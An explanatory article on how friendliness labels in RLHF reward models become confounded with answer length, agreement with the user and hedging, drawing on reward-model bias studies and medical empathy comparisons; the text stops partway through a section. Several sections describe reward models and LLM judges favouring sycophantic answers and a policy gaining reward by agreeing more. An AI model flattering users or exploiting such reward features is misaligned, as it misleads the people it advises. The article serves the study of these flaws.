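# Friendliness labels in reward models and their confounding with length, agreement and hedging

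## How a judgement of friendliness becomes a training signal

Developers first train a chatbot's language model to predict text, which gives it fluency and broad knowledge. Later they train it on judgements of its answers, so that it writes the kind of answer people want. This later stage is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually relies on a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number representing the answer's quality. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

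Some of these judgements concern friendliness, because people ask chatbots for advice, comfort and company as well as facts, and companies want answers that come across as kind. A friendliness label is a rating or choice, made by a person or another model, that records how warm, friendly or empathetic an answer is. But a friendly answer may also run longer, take the user's side or put bad news gently, and a reward model trained on the labels can learn to reward those features instead of friendliness.

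### From one rater's choice to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to review her plan to put her savings into a dog-grooming van. Her forecast assumes twenty one-hour appointments a day. The chatbot writes two answers. In the first, which is three sentences long, it says that twenty one-hour appointments do not fit into a working day, that the limit is closer to eight, and that the van loses money at eight. In the second, which is four paragraphs long, it praises her love of animals, calls the plan exciting, tells her she is right about the demand, and mentions near the end that the schedule might feel a little tight at first. A rater who is asked "Which answer is friendlier?" reads both and picks the long one.

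The dataset now holds one more entry, made up of the user's question, the answer that won and the answer that lost. The next step is to fit a reward model to thousands of such entries. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra final layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a single number. To connect those numbers to raters' choices, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the version for reward models:

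$$P(\text{answer 1 beats answer 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same question, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. As the gap widens, the probability approaches 1 or 0.

Suppose the untrained reward model scores the long, warm answer 0.4 and the short, frank one 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.31 that a rater picks the warm answer. In this case the rater did pick it. Developers measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, about 1.17 here, and adjust the model's internal weights to reduce it. If the scores later become 1.5 for the warm answer and 0.7 for the frank one, the difference is +0.8, the probability rises to 0.69 and the error falls to 0.37.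 The training pressure on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, so it also falls, from 0.69 to 0.31. Scores of 11.5 and 10.7 would give the same probability of 0.69 because only the difference matters, so a score of 1.5 on its own does not mean "fairly friendly" or anything else.

This calculation does not include the rater's reason for choosing an answer. One rater may have chosen the warm answer for its considerate tone, another because it did not tell the user that her plan fails, and a third because four paragraphs looked like more effort than three sentences. All three choices produce the same entry in the dataset. Some developers also record how strongly the rater preferred the winner. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on this kind of training, Meta did so for its Llama 2 models and subtracted a margin from the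 score difference, so that a clear win had to produce a wider gap, but dropped the margin for Llama 3. The margin reflects the strength of the preference but not the reason for it. The reward model can lower its error by using any features that separate winners from losers across the dataset.

Three of these features matter most here. Length is the amount of text in an answer, whether or not it all carries information. Agreement is siding with the user's stated view, right or wrong. Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, whether to soften a correction, keep a statement vague or admit uncertainty. The warm answer about the grooming van has more of each than the frank one, so the rater's single choice counts in favour of all three at once, a problem statisticians call confounding.

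In the last step, no rater compares the answers. The chatbot in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers to a large set of questions, and the reward model scores them. An optimisation algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it began. The cycle repeats over thousands of batches or more. When another user presents a weak plan, the reward model scores the policy's answers using whatever it learned from earlier comparisons, including the one about the van.

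### What warmth means, and how it differs from helpfulness

"Friendly" is a loose word, and researchers mostly prefer "warm". *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) defines a language model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, which signals that the model is trustworthy, friendly and sociable. By this definition, a chatbot's answers can be warm even if it has no intentions, because warmth depends on what the reader infers.

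The definition comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that people judge others mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth refers to whether someone means to help or harm, and competence to whether they can act on that intention. People typically rate friends high on warmth and threats low, and they tend to see professionals and leaders as competent whether or not they find them warm.

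To apply the definition, Ibrahim and colleagues chose features of text that they could increase: expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", an informal register and validating language. Validation means telling users that their feelings, actions or beliefs are reasonable, but validating a feeling differs from validating a belief. The van's owner may reasonably feel excited even though her belief that twenty appointments fit into a day is false. A measure of warmth that counts validating language is therefore close to a measure of agreement, even before any rater has made a choice.

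Helpfulness is a different quality from friendliness. The guidelines for HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models that NVIDIA released in 2024, give the top mark for helpfulness to an answer that fully meets the spirit of the request and the bottom mark to one that misses the essence of what the user wanted. They also describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating. Correctness has its own scale, with a box to tick when an answer fails to address a false premise or mistake in the question. The warm answer about the van would probably get that tick, because it barely addresses the arithmetic behind the forecast. Neither definition prevents an answer from being both friendly and helpful. An answer could be both and still disagree with the user if it acknowledged the work that went into the plan, said plainly that the schedule cannot hold, and offered to rebuild the forecast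 around eight appointments.

### Four forms of friendliness label

The van example used the simplest case, in which a rater compares two answers on one question, their friendliness. Few reward models in the published literature are trained on such a label. Friendliness mostly enters training in other ways, which differ in how much a developer can find out afterwards about what the label rewarded.

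Raters can score each quality of an answer on its own scale. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model with five outputs to predict these ratings directly, so it does not need the Bradley–Terry formula. They then combined the outputs into a single weighted score. In the smaller of their two models, verbosity had a weight of −0.4, so wordiness lowered an answer's score. A developer who has only a record of which answers won cannot make this adjustment, because a model trained on that record has no separate verbosity output.

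The verbosity scale measures wordiness against what the question calls for, so two answers of equal length can get different scores. In one worked example from the guidelines, the question is whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The bare answer "No" gets full marks for helpfulness and zero for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

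HelpSteer2 has no scale for warmth. OpenAssistant, a dataset that more than 13,000 volunteers built, comes closer with a five-point scale from rude to polite. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) explains that volunteers considered whether a message used words like "please" or was dismissive or insulting. Politeness is narrower than warmth, since a curt official letter can be polite. Some research on evaluating chatbots does include ratings of empathy. *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting* (2023) uses a dataset called iEval, in which people acted out 480 emotional situations with each of four chatbots and then rated each chatbot separately on politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and making sense. These ratings were meant for comparing finished chatbots, but a developer could use such ratings to check whether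 "empathetic" and "likable" moved together, and whether either moved with repetition.

An overall preference label records which of two answers is better, but not whether warmth or any other quality was the reason. Anthropic's helpfulness dataset is a well-documented example. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. Workers could also indicate how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, which left about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. If a worker found a kind reply more helpful than a brusque one, the label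 recorded that the kind reply was preferred, but not that kindness was the reason.

Written guidelines limit this freedom without removing it. OpenAssistant instructed volunteers who wrote replies to be friendly and approachable. Volunteers who ranked the replies were to judge how well they followed the guidelines, giving priority to factual accuracy and helpfulness. They were also to penalise replies that lacked adequate warnings or caveats or included superfluous detail, but not to penalise length itself. A reply that admitted to not knowing the answer was to rank above a wrong one and below a right one. The resulting ranking combines friendliness, caveats and concision in one order. Kilcher and colleagues merged several volunteers' rankings into a consensus order for training preference models, and the politeness ratings are separate from it.

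The thumbs-up button gives the loosest kind of overall label, because users who press it follow no guideline and compare no alternatives. They may press it because they are grateful for a correct answer or because they enjoyed a compliment. OpenAI said in May 2025 that an update to ChatGPT had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses.

**An automatic warmth score.** A computer program can also score warmth from the text alone. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, built such a measure from GPT-2, an early and small language model whose only task here is to estimate how probable a piece of text is. The program places short phrases in front of an answer. The warm phrases are "The friend said", "The lover said", "The mentor said" and "The idol said", and the cold ones name a stranger, an enemy, an examiner and a dictator. The score compares the two groups:

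$$T = \log \frac{P(\text{warm phrases} + \text{answer})}{P(\text{cold phrases} + \text{answer})}$$

Each P is the sum of GPT-2's probabilities over the four phrases in the group, averaged over a hundred runs. A text that is twice as probable with the warm speakers as with the cold ones scores about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and a text that fits both groups equally scores zero. The program reads only the first 300 characters, which for the long answer about the van would include the praise but not the remark about the schedule.

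Cheng and colleagues checked the measure against four human annotators, who judged whether texts came from a warm or a cold speaker. Its best-known use is in the *Nature* study, where Ibrahim and colleagues tracked how warm their models became during training but didn't use the measure as a reward. Cheng and colleagues did use a related score from the same work in training. It measures how human-like a text sounds by comparing "he said" and "she said" with "it said". To make answers less human-like, they used this score in a method that trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Anyone can inspect the formula of an automatic score, but the score also reflects every association in GPT-2's training text between friends and how they talk, including their tendency to agree with each other.

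An **LLM judge** is a language model that follows written instructions to rate or compare answers. Developers use LLM judges because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper that introduced training on a model's own judgements of harm, lists sixteen principles for choosing between two answers. One is to choose the answer that responds "in a more friendly, amiable, conscientious, and socially acceptable manner". Another is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. Both principles combine friendliness with other qualities, and the judge makes a single choice based on all of them together.

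Developers control such a judge mainly through the wording of its instructions. A widely used prompt, reproduced in the RLHF Book, tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the length of the answers. The list omits warmth, but a judge can still favour it. Newer systems for emotional support break the verdict into parts. *Kardia-R1* (2025) argues that a single opaque score gives little insight into what training rewards, so it scores answers against a rubric with separate axes, including emotional grounding, contextual reasoning and consistency with the user's personality. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a new rubric at every turn of the conversation. It divides empathy into cognitive, affective and proactive parts and shifts their weights as the user's needs change. The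 model that writes these rubrics learned partly from human preference data, so people's unexplained choices still shape what the rubrics reward.

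## What it means for a friendliness label to be confounded

Raters rarely explain their choices, so a developer has to work out afterwards what the raters were rewarding when they labeled an answer friendly. Suppose the labels in a dataset rise with the length of the answers, with how often the answers validate the user's feelings, and with how much the raters liked them overall. Treating all three as confounding and correcting for them in the same way would be a mistake, because a correction that suits length would do harm if applied to validation and would not work on a rater's general liking.

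### Length, validation and the halo effect

A confounder is a feature that varies with the quality being judged, so the effect of one on the label can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Length is the clearest example. When a user is frightened by a letter about a missed tax deadline, a warm answer tends to be longer than a brusque one, because reassuring the user and offering help takes more words. Length and warmth will therefore rise together in a dataset of such answers, even if the raters care only about warmth. But a writer can still make a short answer warm or a long one cold.

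When warmer responses also tend to be longer, the effects of warmth and length can be mistaken for each other. If raters take length as a sign of effort and score longer responses higher, a developer may attribute the higher scores to warmth. If raters ignore length and reward only warmth, a reward model trained on their ratings may still learn to score longer responses higher.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it when the question and all other features are held fixed. Any other feature is "structurally relevant". By this definition, length is spurious if the true reward depends only on kindness.

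Validating a user's feelings is usually part of being friendly, so it is not a confounder in the strict sense. Suppose a user writes that her dog died last week and she can't concentrate at work. An answer might include a remark that grief like this is normal, followed by advice on how to raise it with her manager. Most raters would find the answer colder without the remark about grief. A developer who corrected for validation here would discard some of the friendliness that the label is meant to measure.

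The developer still has to decide which kinds of validation should count as warmth. In the grooming-van example, raters may hear warmth both in "it makes sense that you're excited" and in "you're right about the demand". If they count both, the label matches what they mean by warmth. A developer who wants to count only the first has to give raters a narrower definition in their instructions, because no statistical adjustment can determine which meaning the developer intended.

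A third possibility is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person or thing affects judgements of its particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. Students who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students were unaware of this influence, so asking raters whether an answer's friendliness swayed them may not reveal much.

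In a halo effect, the ratings correlate because of the rater rather than the text. Someone who enjoys an answer may rate its friendliness, accuracy and clarity higher together, so the ratings will correlate even across answers whose actual qualities do not. This weakens the case for separate scales, because when a developer uses one rating to adjust another from the same rater, both partly reflect the same impression. It is better to collect the ratings differently, for example by having a different group of raters score each quality.

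LLM judges have a version of the problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays and found a halo effect: the sub-scores a model gave in a single call reflected a common impression of the essay. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the models than in trained human graders. Grading essays is different from rating warmth, but separate calls would be easy to try on a judge that scores warmth and accuracy.

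### How agreement earns a reward that no rater gave

Confounding can enter a reward model even when the raters make no mistakes. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Let W be an answer's warmth and A its agreement with the user, both standardised to mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.6. Raters reward only warmth, so the label is Y = W. The reward model measures warmth with noise, as X = W + e, where e has variance 1 and is unrelated to the other variables. It measures agreement without error, which is a simplification, though "you're right" is probably easier to detect than kindness.

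The best linear fit chooses a weight b for observed warmth and a weight c for agreement so that bX + cA comes as close as possible to Y, measured by the average squared error. Setting the derivatives of that error to zero gives two equations:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X)\,b + \operatorname{Cov}(X,A)\,c = \operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,A)\,b + \operatorname{Var}(A)\,c = \operatorname{Cov}(A,Y)$$

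The variance of observed warmth is 1 + 1 = 2, because the noise adds to the variance of warmth itself. The noise does not affect the covariances, so Cov(X, A) and Cov(A, Y) are both 0.6 and Cov(X, Y) is 1. The equations become:

$$2b + 0.6c = 1, \qquad 0.6b + c = 0.6$$

The second equation gives c = 0.6 − 0.6b. Substituting this into the first gives 1.64b = 0.64, so b = 0.39 and c = 0.37. Agreement gets nearly as much weight as observed warmth, although no rater cared about agreement.

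The fit gives weight to agreement because agreement contains information about warmth that the noisy reading lacks. An answer that looks only moderately warm but agrees with the user is probably warmer than it looks. Using agreement cuts the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.39, so the fit is sound for predicting the labels. But when the same weights are used to train a chatbot, a policy that agrees more without becoming warmer gains 0.37 in reward for each standard deviation of extra agreement, even though the raters would not have rated it any higher.

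Without the noise, the variance of X falls to 1 and the equations change to:

$$b + 0.6c = 1, \qquad 0.6b + c = 0.6$$

Their solution is b = 1 and c = 0. Agreement still correlates with warmth at 0.6, but its weight vanishes. In general, with noise of variance v, the weights are:

$$b = \frac{0.64}{0.64 + v}, \qquad c = \frac{0.6\,v}{0.64 + v}$$

A noise variance of 0.25 gives agreement a weight of 0.17, and a variance of 4 gives it 0.52. The weight is also zero if warmth and agreement are uncorrelated, no matter how noisy the measure of warmth is. So the false reward arises only when the two are correlated in the data and the quality that raters care about is measured imperfectly.

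A reward model trained on paired comparisons fits a logistic curve to differences in score, so its exact weights would differ, but using agreement would help it for the same reason. Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward model's "linear reliance" on each feature with weights of this kind, taken from the best linear approximation to the reward. They point out that the weights depend on the set of answers as well as on the reward model. The same model can therefore appear to rely on agreement in one dataset and hardly at all in another.

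Statisticians call the underlying problem residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools, so sales and deaths rise together. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to about zero, but adjusting for people's rough ratings of how hot the day felt left a correlation of 0.33. This false link between ice cream and drowning was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

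Collecting more data does not remove the false association. A larger sample only makes it easier to detect, and in the warmth example a million labels would only make the estimate of 0.37 more precise. Measuring the true cause more accurately does reduce it. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, proved that the false association with an exactly measured feature grows as the measure of the true cause gets noisier. They traced Westfall and Yarkoni's earlier finding, that false positives were most common at moderate noise, to the assumption that both variables were equally noisy. That finding had seemed to imply that a very poor measure could be safer than a fair one.

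### Why correlations cannot identify the rewarded feature

Suppose a developer finds that warmth, agreement and friendliness labels all correlate. Warm writers may also tend to agree, while raters respond only to the warmth. Or agreeing may make an answer feel warm, and the warmth then earns the label. Zoh and colleagues show that these two causal arrangements, and a third in which the two features merely correlate, can produce exactly the same table of correlations. The developer therefore cannot tell from the table whether agreement is a by-product, like length in the tax example, or contributes to the warmth, like validation in the dead dog example.

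Comparing average scores has the same problem. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward model tested for its response to positive sentiment. If the negative texts in the test set contain more typos, the positive ones will score higher on average even if the model is insensitive to sentiment.

Reading the answers closely does not reliably show why one scored higher either. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers and name the behaviours that had given the winner its higher score. They then tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the losing answer, which should have raised its score, and removing it from the winning one, which should have lowered it. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. A quarter would pass by chance if each score were equally likely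 to rise or fall.

These tests rest on a different kind of evidence. A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. If adding agreement to an answer raises its score while its warmth, length and content stay the same, then the reward model rewards agreement. Across many questions, the average difference in score is what statisticians call the average treatment effect:

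$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\right]$$

Here R is the reward model's score, x is the question, and y₁ and y₀ are the versions of the answer with and without the feature. The pairs show what the reward model responds to, but people have to judge the same pairs to determine whether it should.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Pairs of answers that differ only in friendliness are not readily available, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite existing answers. The model tends to make other changes too. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typos without being asked. If the original answer has typos and the rewrite does not, comparing the two also measures the effect of the typos.

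RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) deals with this by rewriting twice. It rewrites a warm answer to be cold, then rewrites the cold version to be warm again. It compares these two rewrites because both should have the clean spelling and any other habits the rewriter introduces. If the original answer is cold, RATE rewrites it to be warm first, then cold again.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly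 gave a difference of zero. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

For widely used reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of using simple averages.

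The proof that the method works needs two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature under study. Correcting typos plausibly meets the first condition, since a rewriter does it in both directions. Warmth is less likely to, because a rewriter asked to make an answer warmer will often add a reassuring sentence, and one asked to make it colder will often delete one. The warm version is then longer whichever direction the rewrite goes, so the second rewrite does not cancel the difference.

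The feature being changed also depends on how the rewriting instruction is worded. Reber and colleagues note that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" define different features. Similarly, an instruction to "be warmer" leaves warmth undefined, so the rewriter may also make the response agree with the user.

### What people and models chose when one feature changed

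Bharadwaj and colleagues show most directly that reward models and people respond differently to such features. They used the RATE procedure to build pairs of answers for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. All the judgements were overall preferences between two answers, and nobody was asked which answer was warmer.

The questions varied with the feature. For length, structure and jargon, they came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" next to classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is plainly a fault. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers. Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference dataset, then scored the answers.

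People judged 100 pairs for each feature. Each pair received three votes, and the majority decided. Most voters were paid online participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers labelled them, which makes that comparison less independent than the others.

Two measures summarise the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature is chosen. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. A model could match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated if it chose the longer answer as often as they do but on different questions.

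The reward models picked the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people picked it in 33.7%. The models picked the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about as often, and miscalibration on structure was low. The models did not favour jargon outright, choosing the more technical version in 47.5% of pairs, but people chose it in only 20.9%. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% over the five features.

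The results for sycophancy were different. The instruction for these rewrites was to make the answer more agreeable, for example by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without overdoing it. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. LLM judges chose it far more often. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which picked the sycophantic answer in about 75–85% of pairs. This is the study's most worrying figure for developers who replace human raters with an LLM judge, though it comes from early 2025 models and a prompt that asked only which response was better.

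The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, but that majority was itself unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement among the voters as 1 for a unanimous pair and two-thirds for a split of two to one, and the average for sycophancy was 74.1%. Three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would average 75%. The overall rates of choice are therefore more informative here than the disagreement on individual pairs.

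People mildly disliked the five features when they stood out (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward model tended to favour them (+0.36). The training data may partly explain this difference. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, an answer structured as a list won 65.5% of the time against one that wasn't, and an answer containing jargon won 54.4% of the time against one without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify such imbalances, and they retrained the models on counterfactual pairs to reduce the effect. However, the comparison with the training data is only correlational, since a list in a natural answer may come with better organisation or more content.

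The sample pairs in the study also show how hard it is to change one feature alone. The instruction for length was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which no writer can do literally. In the length example, the longer version of a sentence on the benefits of exercise also adds detail (jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day), jargon ("muscular fortification" for "strengthens muscles") and a hedge (people "may experience" the benefits). In the sycophancy example, the flattering version also drops a mention of research, so a person who rejects it may be reacting to the flattery or to the missing evidence.

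### Searching for biases that nobody listed

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested features they already suspected, while *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a system that looks for unknown ones. Wang and colleagues define a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's score on average, even though a capable LLM judge usually prefers the version without it. They use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge because collecting human judgements on every candidate would cost too much.

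To start the search, a language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences in score. A second model rewrites answers to add each feature, and the reward model and the judge assess the results. The system keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the cycle. One run began with spelling errors, which lowered the score, then tried repeated words, which lowered it further, and eventually tried extra spaces between words. The reward model scored political answers higher when they had triple spaces, which no reasonable rater would do.

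The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases from 20 topics, and 10 of them held up statistically on new questions for both the reward model and the judge. In a related test, adding invented details to answers about fictitious events raised the score by 2.52 points on average, while the judge chose the embellished version only about 16% of the time.

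Some of the 17 candidates are close to friendliness. One was ending an answer to a programming question with "Hope this helps!" Another was telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that staying vigilant shows responsible scepticism, which validates the person's attitude if not quite the theory. Emotional support was among the 20 topics but yielded no candidates. This is weak evidence that the reward model has no bias on that topic, because the method counts a feature as a bias only if the judge rates it unfavourably. If the judge favours agreeable answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found earlier models did, the search would miss the features that matter most for friendliness.

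He and colleagues instead train a model to explain a reward model's scores, using the two-way rewriting test as feedback. The trained explainers passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, usually more often than GPT-4o. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they report a preference for "friendly, validating, or engaged conversational framing", which they suggest might be connected with sycophancy. Because this description combines friendliness and validation, it doesn't show which one raises the score. One of their six suspected biases has a similar overlap. Restating the user's details or emotions to seem thorough and empathetic could, in a conversation about grief, be either padding or what a kind listener does.

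Both methods depend on the quality of the rewrites. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits and used three rewriting models from different companies, so that one model's quirk would not be mistaken for a bias. One of the three, GPT-5 mini, graded how cleanly the pairs isolated the feature, including some of its own, and gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10. To save money, the researchers generally compared the rewrite with the original answer and skipped the second rewrite, so the comparison still includes any change that all three rewriters tend to make. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the feature is completely separated from everything else. This hardly matters for a feature like triple spacing, because a rewriter can add spaces without changing any words. But making an answer less agreeable means changing what it says to the user, and a reader may well find the new wording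 colder.

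## What people reward when they judge warmth

Counterfactual pairs can show what a reward model responds to, but developers also need to know what leads people to call an answer warm. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have asked doctors, patients and online volunteers to rate the empathy or compassion of written replies. Although they collected these ratings to compare chatbots with professionals, not to train reward models, each rating is a friendliness label. The replies also differ in length, validation and many other ways.

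### Longer answers and higher empathy ratings

The best-known of these studies, and one of the earliest, is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers to medical questions. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, they gave ChatGPT the same questions. Health professionals then read each question with both answers in random order, without knowing who had written which. Three of them judged each pair, for a total of 585 evaluations. They chose the better answer, then rated both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "empathy or bedside manner".

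In a study by Ayers and colleagues, evaluators gave a chatbot's answers an average of 3.65 for empathy and physicians' answers an average of 2.15. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, meaning an average score of 4 or more, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. They preferred the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. But the chatbot's answers were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words against 52. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators, who were also coauthors, may have mistaken the extra length for empathy.

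They also repeated the comparison using only the longer physician answers, because they assumed that patients may ask longer questions in clinics than on the forum. The preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4% when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and to 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. Longer physician answers also scored higher for empathy, though still below the chatbot's. This suggests that length, or something correlated with it, explains part of the chatbot's lead. It does not show how much of the lead would remain at equal length, because the longest quarter of physician answers included some as short as 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168.

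The paper prints six of the exchanges with their scores, and the long answers among them did not always rate highly. The chatbot's answer to a user who had splashed bleach in an eye opened with sympathy and scored 4.67 for empathy. Its answer to a user with bleeding and painful swelling was about as long but went straight to a list of possible causes, and it scored 2.00. Sympathy doesn't fully explain the scores either, since a similarly long answer about a head injury expressed none and also scored 4.67.

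The head injury exchange also suggests how friendliness can affect an overall preference label. The three evaluators rated the physician's answer higher for quality, 4.67 to 4.33, and the chatbot's answer higher for empathy, 4.67 to 2.33, and all three preferred the chatbot's answer. In an exchange about a lingering cough, however, the chatbot's answer scored slightly higher on both scales, but only one evaluator preferred it. Across the full set, quality and empathy ratings correlated at 0.59 for the physicians' answers and 0.32 for the chatbot's, so the evaluators were not just giving the same rating twice.

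In a later study, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) tried to equalise length from the start. For *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, they took 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told three chatbots to keep to the physicians' average of 125 words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close, averaging 136 and 140 words, but Claude averaged 198. Specialists in cancer care rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The average empathy ratings were 2.43 for the physicians, 3.17 for GPT-3.5, 3.28 for GPT-4 and 3.62 for Claude.

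The two chatbots that roughly kept to the length limit still led the physicians by 0.74 and 0.85 points on empathy, which is good evidence that length does not explain the whole difference. However, the lengths matched only on average. The physicians' answers varied in length far more than the chatbots', so many individual pairs must have been unequal. Longer answers also received higher empathy ratings among the physicians' answers and Claude's. Chen and colleagues did not find this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but those models' answers varied so little in length that an effect would have been hard to detect.

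Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, tested whether length predicts compassion ratings. Thirty people rated replies from ChatGPT, Claude and British health workers in nine scenarios, such as calming a patient after a long wait. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, and the health workers averaged 2.6. Length explained about 48% of the variation in the average scores, but the chatbots generally wrote the longer replies, so this figure may partly reflect who wrote them. The chatbots' replies were about 113 characters longer in one scenario and 433 in another, yet their lead in compassion was 1.2 points in both.

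The highest- and lowest-scoring replies in that study show why length is hard to treat as padding. The lowest-scoring reply used four short sentences to tell a patient that the lab needed another blood sample, ending with "Sorry about that." The highest-scoring reply contained an apology for a long wait, an offer of a blanket, water or snacks, and a promise of regular updates. Cutting it to the length of the lowest-scoring reply would remove most of those offers, which a patient would probably miss.

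Newer chatbots still write longer answers than physicians. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, gave 100 questions from a telehealth site to two models available in May 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 889 words, GPT-4o 477 and the physicians 194. Nobody rated these answers for empathy, but two of the researchers coded the emotion in each sentence. Neutral sentences were the most common kind in every physician's answer and in 99 of each chatbot's 100 answers. The chatbots' answers still tended to express a wider range of emotions, perhaps partly because they had more sentences.

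### Validation, reassurance and the impression of hurry

Ayers and colleagues did not examine which features of the chatbot's answers made them seem empathetic. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) studied this using 65 of the same questions and both answers to each.

They varied two things at random: whether participants read the physician's answer or the chatbot's, and whether the instructions named a physician or a chatbot as the author. Some participants therefore read a chatbot's answer in the belief that a physician had written it. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and gave five ratings from 1 to 5. Of the 2,484 people recruited, 1,454 passed the checks, which included remembering the stated author. Their average ratings were:

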